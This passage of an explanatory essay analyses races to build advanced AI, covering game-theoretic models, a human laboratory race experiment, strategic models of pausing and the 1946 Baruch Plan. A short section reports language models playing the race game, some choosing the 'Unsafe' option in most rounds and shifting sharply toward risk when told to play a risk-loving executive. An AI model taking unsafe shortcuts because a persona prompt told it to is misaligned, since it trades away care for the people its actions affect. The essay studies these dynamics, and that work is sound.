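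A government could also take over its country's developers and merge them, as in the proposed American "Manhattan Project" for AGI. That would reduce three frontier companies to one project, but China would still have its own developers and a new reason to hurry. A single project could end the competition only if advanced AI gave it a decisive advantage. People who expect very fast self-improvement have good reason to take this possibility seriously, but the current evidence is against it, because three companies are close together at the frontier and others are months behind.

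### How many is "many"?

A defensible count of the actors able to build advanced AI today is three companies at the frontier and perhaps ten more that could reach its present level within about a year. Nearly all of them are in the United States or China. This count excludes most of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, which never had a realistic chance, and the millions of people who download open-weight models, since they depend on somebody else to train them.

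An agreement would be easier to reach and enforce with a dozen companies than with thousands, because they are easier to bring together and inspect. But a dozen is enough for development to continue if some of them stopped. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would hardly slow down. If all three frontier companies stopped, Epoch AI's average gap suggests that a Chinese developer would reach the level of their current public models in about seven months, or somewhat later if it had been relying on those models for distillation.

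## Why developers may race even when they would prefer not to

A developer that stops on its own gives up its place at the frontier and barely slows the field, so its leaders may keep going even if they believe the whole industry is moving too fast. They are then in a race, where actors develop faster or less carefully because others are developing too. Whether they can stop racing depends largely on what each would gain by continuing while the others held back.

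### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists call a choice dominant if it is best for an actor whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If the whole audience at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage, so people stay standing, although they would all see just as well if everyone sat.

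Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pause or race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcomes are worth this much to them:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

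Trust does not help them, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would pause. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine of more than 1 for anyone who races.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In this game, racing alone is worth less than pausing together:

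| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Now A does best by doing whatever B does, so there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. Two developers who both want to pause can still end up racing because neither is sure the other will pause, but a convincing promise to pause would be enough to prevent this.

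Developers may pause even in a prisoner's dilemma if they expect to play it again. Suppose they face the same choice with each new generation of models, and each will race in every later round once the other has raced. A developer that races first gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Pausing is then worthwhile as long as there is always at least a 50% chance of another round. But if the first winner can dominate everyone else, the others have no later round in which to punish it.

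### Which game describes AI

People who argue that "if we don't build it, they will" usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) traces the case for racing between states to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or soon will be.

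They object that a race between two states is worse for both than its supporters think, because it makes war and loss of control more likely. Their payoff table therefore lowers the value of both states racing from 2 to 1. That change alone does not remove the dilemma, because pausing while the other side races is worth 0, so racing is still the better reply. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less than pausing together.

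The value of racing while others hold back depends on how much the winner gains and how likely it is to lose control of what it built in a hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the gain would be decisive, because a lead of one generation may be too small to dominate anyone and a state that fell behind could sabotage the leader's data centers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that the race may or may not be a stag hunt, depending on the size of the danger shared by all, and that rivals are most likely to be stuck racing when they are nearly level.

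Companies probably face a situation closer to the prisoner's dilemma than states do. A company that keeps developing AI while its rivals pause soon wins their customers, whether or not anyone ever builds advanced AI, and most of the danger falls on other people. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes such early returns in its model of competing states, but these returns matter even more to a company that has to pay for its data centers.

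A developer's public statements do not show whether it thinks it is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's leaders, for example, have said that they want the whole industry to slow down. A developer in a stag hunt would mean this, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say it, because it gains most when its rivals pause and it does not. Letting inspectors in would be better evidence of sincerity, since a developer that plans to cheat has reason to refuse.

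### Racing to the precipice

Developers seldom choose between stopping and going as fast as they can. More often they decide how much testing to do before the next release. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice, with these rules:

- There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
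- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. A less capable rival, with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.5, scores 0.5 and wins. The world then faces a 50% chance of disaster.

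In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to a rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance raises its expected payoff by *ε* × *se*/*μ*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but only if this team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the loss equals the gain, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1.

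A team gains as much from cutting corners on safety when it has many rivals as when it has few, but its carelessness is less likely to do harm because it is less likely to win. If five teams are evenly matched, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so each reasons that its own carelessness will probably make no difference and takes less care. As a result, whichever team wins will have been careless.

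With *μ* = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams know the capability of | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only themselves | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

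More surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to cut safety enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At half the enmity, it could choose 0.6. Teams without information about capabilities cannot react to a rival just behind them.

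AI developers know a lot about each other. Public tests rank each new AI system soon after its release, and the three leading companies are close together. This is the dangerous situation in this model of a race. But developers would need much of the same information to agree on limits and check that others kept to them. Armstrong and his coauthors recognize that secrecy can get in the way of trust, though teams in their model cannot make agreements.

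The results also depend heavily on how much speed a developer gains by skimping on safety. If *μ* rises from 2 to 5, the risk for five hostile teams that know nothing about anyone's capability falls from 60% to zero. If a company saves three weeks by skipping its safety tests, and rivals are typically three months apart, skipping the tests would rarely change who wins. Skimping would matter much more if safety work took up half of the company's researchers and chips. Outsiders don't know enough about the companies to say what *μ* is, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts.

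Other assumptions make the model more pessimistic. At full enmity, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster, but few people would agree if the disaster were human extinction. In the model, customers and governments never reward a team for being careful, and the contest ends with the first powerful AI, so a careful team that comes second cannot catch up. Another assumption is optimistic, since a team that chooses complete safety is certain not to cause a disaster itself, and no AI company can promise that today.

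The model's main limitation as support for the forecast that many actors will develop advanced AI is that no team can drop out. Because the number of teams is assumed, the model explains why competitors might be careless but not why there are several of them.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational if others would get there anyway, because a firm that quit would lose its chance at the prize and still face the danger.

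### When one mistaken actor is enough

Besides competition, developers face the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken actor is enough to cause harm even if everyone wants the common good. This helps explain why distrustful founders keep starting AI companies.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes *N* actors who each estimate the value of some step, such as releasing a powerful model. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 5% for one actor, 23% for five and 64% for twenty.

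One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, expecting a few rabbits to do little harm, and they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The calculation assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but AI developers' errors probably are not, because their researchers read the same papers, use similar tests and move between the same companies. If all twenty actors always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one went ahead would fall from 64% to 5%. As an intermediate case, suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared mistake misleads everyone, and otherwise each actor has a separate 1% chance of error. Each actor is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 21%. The drawback is that no actor would object to a shared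 mistake, because all of them would have made it.

Two other things make the curse worse for AI. First, people who thought AI too dangerous mostly never tried to acquire the ability to build it, so the actors who can build it are not a random sample. Bostrom and his coauthors raise this problem when they discuss who should vote on such a decision. Second, once one developer goes ahead, the others have a new reason to follow, even if they had judged the step unsafe.

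An actor that allows for the fact that others have held back may need to be very cautious. In one of the paper's worked examples, the actors' errors have a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, stresses that the curse is not a problem for actors who allow for their own fallibility in this way. The actors could also hold a vote and accept the result. But an AI company would fall behind its rivals if it followed such a rule and they didn't.

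The same arithmetic makes agreements to stop harder to reach. If a good treaty needs twenty signatures and each government has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one refuses is again 64%. Requiring fewer signatures would make agreement more likely, but then the treaty might not bind everyone able to build advanced AI.

Some people think unilateral action does more good than harm, as the title of the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests. Bostrom and his coauthors acknowledge cases that support this view, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. But Bostrom and his coauthors reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so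 hostile to dissent that encouraging people to act alone did them good. AI companies don't seem to face that hostility, since investors pay them to go first.

### People in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an online game in which pairs of strangers played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid slightly more per round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the points.

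The winner, but not the loser, could then lose all their points. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The table shows the average points for players who make the same choice in every round, and how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on.

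| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 | 5 | 56% |

The researchers had registered in advance their main prediction, that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

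The payoffs suggest a possible reason. For players who never vary their choice, the 60% and 90% versions are both stag hunts, so the best choice depends mainly on what the other player will do. But real players could vary their choices, which made cheating more tempting. In a nine-round game with a 60% maximum, a single Unsafe choice against someone who always plays Safe wins the whole prize at a risk of about 7%. Similarly, a company that would never abandon safety testing might still shorten it by a week.

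The researchers added the 10% version later. People chose Unsafe more often in it than in the 60% version, but the two groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. The difference in choices was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the main analysis, an opponent's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. The researchers had not preregistered a prediction about this. In a separate, preregistered analysis of willingness to gamble, the estimated effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

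People who fall behind may well take more risks, as the paper's title claims, but the evidence for this is weaker and only suggestive. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out how players had behaved in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction.

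### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it more often (83%), while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17%) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often.

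Each model played much more uniformly than people did. The researchers sorted the games into eleven patterns of play. Human players showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. The models were also easy to steer. Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

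The researchers also had two OpenAI models play in groups of three, four and five. Armstrong's model suggests that larger groups would take more risk, but neither OpenAI model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. This is a weak test because the payoffs also changed with group size.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the game only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take that test, and the better ones would probably do well on it. But even if a model understands the game, its choices are poor evidence of what people running a company would do.

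### From the laboratory to companies

The human experiment is more informative, because it suggests that ordinary people with no stake in AI tend to take risks when others do. Executives may react the same way, and they have far more to lose than £2. But they also have lawyers, regulators and months to think, and they can talk to each other, which the players could not.

The experiment has two further limits. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player could stay safe by losing, whereas a disaster with advanced AI could harm the losers too. The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. Company records could provide a more direct test. If competition makes developers less careful, the same company should spend less time testing a model when a rival has just released a better one.

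## When a danger shared by all makes restraint worthwhile

A disaster with advanced AI could ruin every developer, including those that had lost the race. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to want the whole field, itself included, to slow down. This is the main theoretical challenge to the argument, because it casts doubt on the premise that each actor has reason to continue regardless of what the others do.

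At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange. In September, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examined when firms that care only about profit would slow down without any agreement.

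### Two firms and a safety threshold

Their model has two firms. Each can develop AI at any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed) and change speed at any time. A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be before it becomes dangerous, given the current state of safety research and institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger unless a firm is above the threshold. While one is, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that is behind adds no danger by catching up.

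Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. In pacing, the leader waits near the threshold while the follower catches up at full speed, and then the two advance together only as fast as safety improves.

Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit by *a* = 10% a year, while its rival's progress lowers it by *b* = 6%. If both race, each firm's profit grows by 4% a year. If safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and both firms keep to it, profits grow by 2% a year with no risk. The firms discount future profits at *r* = 10% a year. A constant yearly risk of losing everything works like an addition to that discount rate, so for two firms that start level with the threshold, the values are:

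- Joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5 times current yearly profit
- Joint racing: 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + risk), which is 14.3 at a yearly risk of 1%, 12.5 at 2% and 11.1 at 3%

Both firms are therefore better off racing together if the risk is below 2% and pacing together if it is above 2%. But this compares only what happens when they do the same thing. It does not settle what each would do on its own, and the conditions for equilibrium are different:

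| Yearly risk above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), which is also where the joint payoffs cross. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*a*, is higher because a firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that halves its speed alone loses 5% of growth a year, but it gets 3% back if its rival slows too.

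At a 3% risk, both firms would prefer pacing, but both race if each expects the other to, much like in a stag hunt. Above 5%, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the risk is worth more than the lost growth. A firm without a lead can't avoid the risk this way, because its rival would cross the threshold anyway.

A shared danger may also fail to restrain firms that recognize it late. In the 3% case, two evenly matched firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose growth by pausing while the danger continued.

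These figures are far too low for AI, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. If joint racing raised profits by 40% a year instead of 4%, pacing would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk of disaster were at least 20%. The discount rate would also have to be above 40%, because the model assumes that the growth never ends. On the other hand, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do not care about anyone a disaster might kill, and firms that did would be more willing to slow down.

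### Safety progress, patience and secrecy

Faster safety progress favors pacing, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the 2% and 5% cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%. But when the risk grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost at full speed.

The model treats *g* as fixed, whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need the newest models, slowing the frontier also slows safety research, and waiting achieves less. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Rendall and colleagues warn that, in reality, even actors trying to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe.

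If the risk is constant, a firm's patience doesn't affect the cutoffs. If the risk rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold, patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the later years, when racing is most dangerous. A company that needs fast growth to cover its spending commitments can't be very patient.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it, a firm can race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. Pacing survives any delay at risks above the upper cutoff, but between the cutoffs it survives only up to a limit, which in the worked example is about 4.8 years at a 3% risk but only five months at 2.1%. Anthropic's charts in early December included an unreleased model from August, so delays of several months are realistic. Fudenberg and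 Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release.

### When a firm doubts that its rival will stop

*Racing to Ruin* covers a harsher case, in which a firm that stops can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster strikes. If it travels quickly, both eventually stop, though each would prefer the other to stop first.

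The outcome is worse if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that it depends on how much the firms trust each other to stop. When trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. When trust is intermediate, they may either stop together or race forever. When trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows.

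A partial improvement in the speed of detection could be worse than none, although only at certain levels of trust. In one of the paper's examples, a race carries a 63% chance of disaster in its first year (if the model's unit of time is a year). Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three years on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together. If it takes one year, they always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, restraint becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough.

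Both papers assume that restraint can remove the danger, either at once or after safety catches up. If some of the danger were permanent, higher existing risk would make firms race for longer, because they would have less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It suggests that telling developers that disaster is probably unavoidable is a poor way to slow them down.

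### A moratorium between two states

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their game, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. A state that races is more likely to win, but its superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it still wins, its superintelligence causes no catastrophe.

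The result depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe is. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. If *C* is 2, the catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it. Their formulas give the smallest *C* at which each state would pause, here with little uncertainty about what it takes to win (σ = 0.1 in their notation):

| | Evenly matched states | Leader has a 90% chance if both choose alike |
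|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | Always |
| Laggard pauses if the other pauses | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Leader pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| Laggard pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 16.8 |

For evenly matched states, a mutual pause is stable once *C* reaches 1.6, but it depends on each state trusting the other until *C* passes 8.9. When one state has a clear lead, the laggard is the obstacle to a mutual pause. At *C* = 2, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.7, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too, so neither needs to trust the other. A smaller advantage from winning also makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the value of winning, the 1.6 threshold in the table falls to 0.8.

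If both states pause in this game, one of them still wins the race safely and loses nothing by the delay. Such a pause is closer to an agreement to develop carefully than to a ban, whereas a real moratorium might require a state to give up the prize for many years. The game also has only two players, one decision and a value of *C* that both agree on. The 15% figure is the authors' interpretation of surveys of AI researchers, and they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

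They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing opinion polls, open letters and official steps such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This is the weakest part of the paper, because President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and public worry doesn't always change what a government is willing to give up. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

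*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, makes a simpler version of this argument. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who thinks that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Suppose each side gets 0 if neither builds superintelligence, a safe win is worth 1, and doom is worth −9. Building alone with a 10% chance of doom is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as not building. At any higher risk, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. If doom is worth −99, the threshold falls to 1%. Ash's 50% threshold applies only to someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

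### If the danger is the same either way

Tan (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival deploy first. If the chance of ruin is 10% in both cases, the expected loss from ruin is the same and cancels out, however large the disaster would be. The actor therefore deploys if winning is worth more than losing, even if its overall expected payoff is negative.

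The models reach different results because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that holds back can lower the danger because its rival may hold back too. In Tan's model, the rival deploys immediately. Tan assumes that more research time makes AGI safer, so two actors who both waited would face less danger, but his comparison leaves out the case where both wait. His result is therefore a good account of what follows if AI is coming regardless, but it is not evidence for that premise.

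A shared danger can even speed up the race if each actor thinks it is safer than its rivals. Suppose an actor puts the chance of ruin at 5% if it wins and 10% if its rival wins, and considers ruin 100 times as bad as the prize is good. The lower risk then adds five times the value of the prize to the benefit of winning. This "saviour premium" grows with the severity of the disaster.

### When actors disagree about the risk

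One optimistic firm can be enough to prevent restraint. In the worked example, suppose one firm puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 6%. By its own estimate, the optimist would get at least 14.3 from racing, whatever its rival does, but only 12.5 from pacing, so it races. Once the optimist has passed the threshold, the worried firm can no longer reduce the danger by slowing down and would only lose profit, so it races too.

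One possible solution is for the worried firm to pay the optimist to pace. The optimist expects to lose 1.8 by pacing, while the worried firm expects to gain 4.2 (12.5 instead of 8.3), so with a payment of 3, both would expect to be better off. Tan similarly finds that sharing the prize can remove the pressure to deploy early. But a firm that hoped for such a payment would have a strong reason to exaggerate its optimism. Antitrust law is another obstacle. According to Lawfare, even an agreed pause might violate it, and paying a competitor to slow down looks worse.

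People who agree about the total risk may still disagree about whether it justifies slowing down, because they expect it to be spread over different lengths of time. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at 10% or more. A 10% risk spread evenly over five years is about 2.1% a year, just above the lower cutoff in the example, but over twenty years it is about 0.5% a year, well below the cutoff.

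More evidence may not settle such disagreements soon. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traced disputes about existential risk from AI to their roots. About 40% of the roots were beliefs about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and only 19% were questions of fact. Developers can check facts together, but they may not learn whose forecast was better until it is too late to slow down.

### More than two developers

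Restraint is still possible with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh argue that if everyone can see at once when a firm stops for good, the result for two firms extends to any number. Past a certain level of danger, the last firm still developing would prefer to stop. The firm before it knows this and stops too, and the same reasoning applies, in turn, to each earlier firm.

That chain depends on every firm being sensible and visible. Each additional firm makes it more likely that at least one will refuse, as with a treaty that needs many signatures. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding states would make a moratorium harder to achieve. Developers that are months behind are a smaller problem at first, because they add no danger until they reach the threshold. But leaders that slow down must accept that these rivals will catch up, and will then need them to slow down too.

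Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Competition can also delay deployment because firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*. This slows the followers but not the firm that has to go first for them to learn anything.

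### Actors who welcome the gamble

Some people might accept a very large risk for a large enough prize. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He writes that, on this view, even high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

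If superintelligence would let someone with 40 years left live for 400, building it now gives them a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills them is below 90%. But delaying it could be better still. Suppose the person has a 10% chance of dying during a ten-year delay. Waiting would still give them a better chance of a long life if it cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to below about 11%.

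Bostrom argues that the best strategy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Haggstrom reports in *Full speed ahead* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. If people who have studied the danger for decades can differ this much about whether to accept it, a dozen developers probably will too.

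The models also assume that people respond to the size of a danger, but the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment hardly did.

### Which premises the models weaken

The models weaken the third premise, that each actor has reason to keep developing AI whatever the others do. The premise fails if the danger is large, reaches the developer itself and depends on what the developer does. A promise to slow down is then worth much more, because rivals who believe it will want to slow down too. The models don't show that AI meets these conditions, and whether it does may depend on whether the developer is a company worried about next year's revenue or a state worried about its survival.

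They also make the fourth premise, that nothing binds all the actors, matter less. Restraint can sometimes hold without a binding authority as long as the actors can see what the others are doing, though somebody would still have to make that possible.

The models assume the other premises, that AI is valuable and that several actors can build it, and they do not cover what happens if one of the motives disappears. Even when pacing succeeds, both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model still compete and keep developing AI, but more slowly.

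## What earlier technologies show about global restraint

The forecast that many competing actors will build advanced AI is weaker if countries have often given up valuable technologies or developed them together. The historical record is mixed. Four features of each technology help explain what happened: how valuable it was to its holders, how many actors could make it, how easily others could detect cheating, and whether a substitute existed.

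### The atomic bomb and its spread

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Advisers led by Oppenheimer had proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the atomic work that could lead to weapons, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. They also wanted to spread the authority's plants over several countries, so that no single country would control them all if the arrangement collapsed.

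The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Baruch Plan threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, which no country could veto. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would keep their bombs until a later stage.

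Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, saw that the Soviets would object because the American plan required them to give up two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of their uranium supplies and of their scientific progress, before the Americans decided whether to proceed. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan that shifted the risk to the Americans. Countries would have to destroy every bomb within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept working on bombs throughout the talks, and the Soviets tested their first in August 1949.

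Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was determined to build a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so neither side badly wanted a deal. Even with more goodwill, inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. Inspections of AI development could expose secrets too, since an inspector who can tell what a data center is training may also learn how its owner trains it.

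*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who write about AI mostly treat the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a warning. Its failure shows that having few parties isn't enough to secure an agreement, because only two governments really mattered at the time. But the plan also shows that a very radical idea, international control of atomic energy, could become official US policy within a year of Hiroshima.

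The UN dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts. Governments then settled for limiting the number of countries with the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them, and the five that already had them promised to work toward disarmament.

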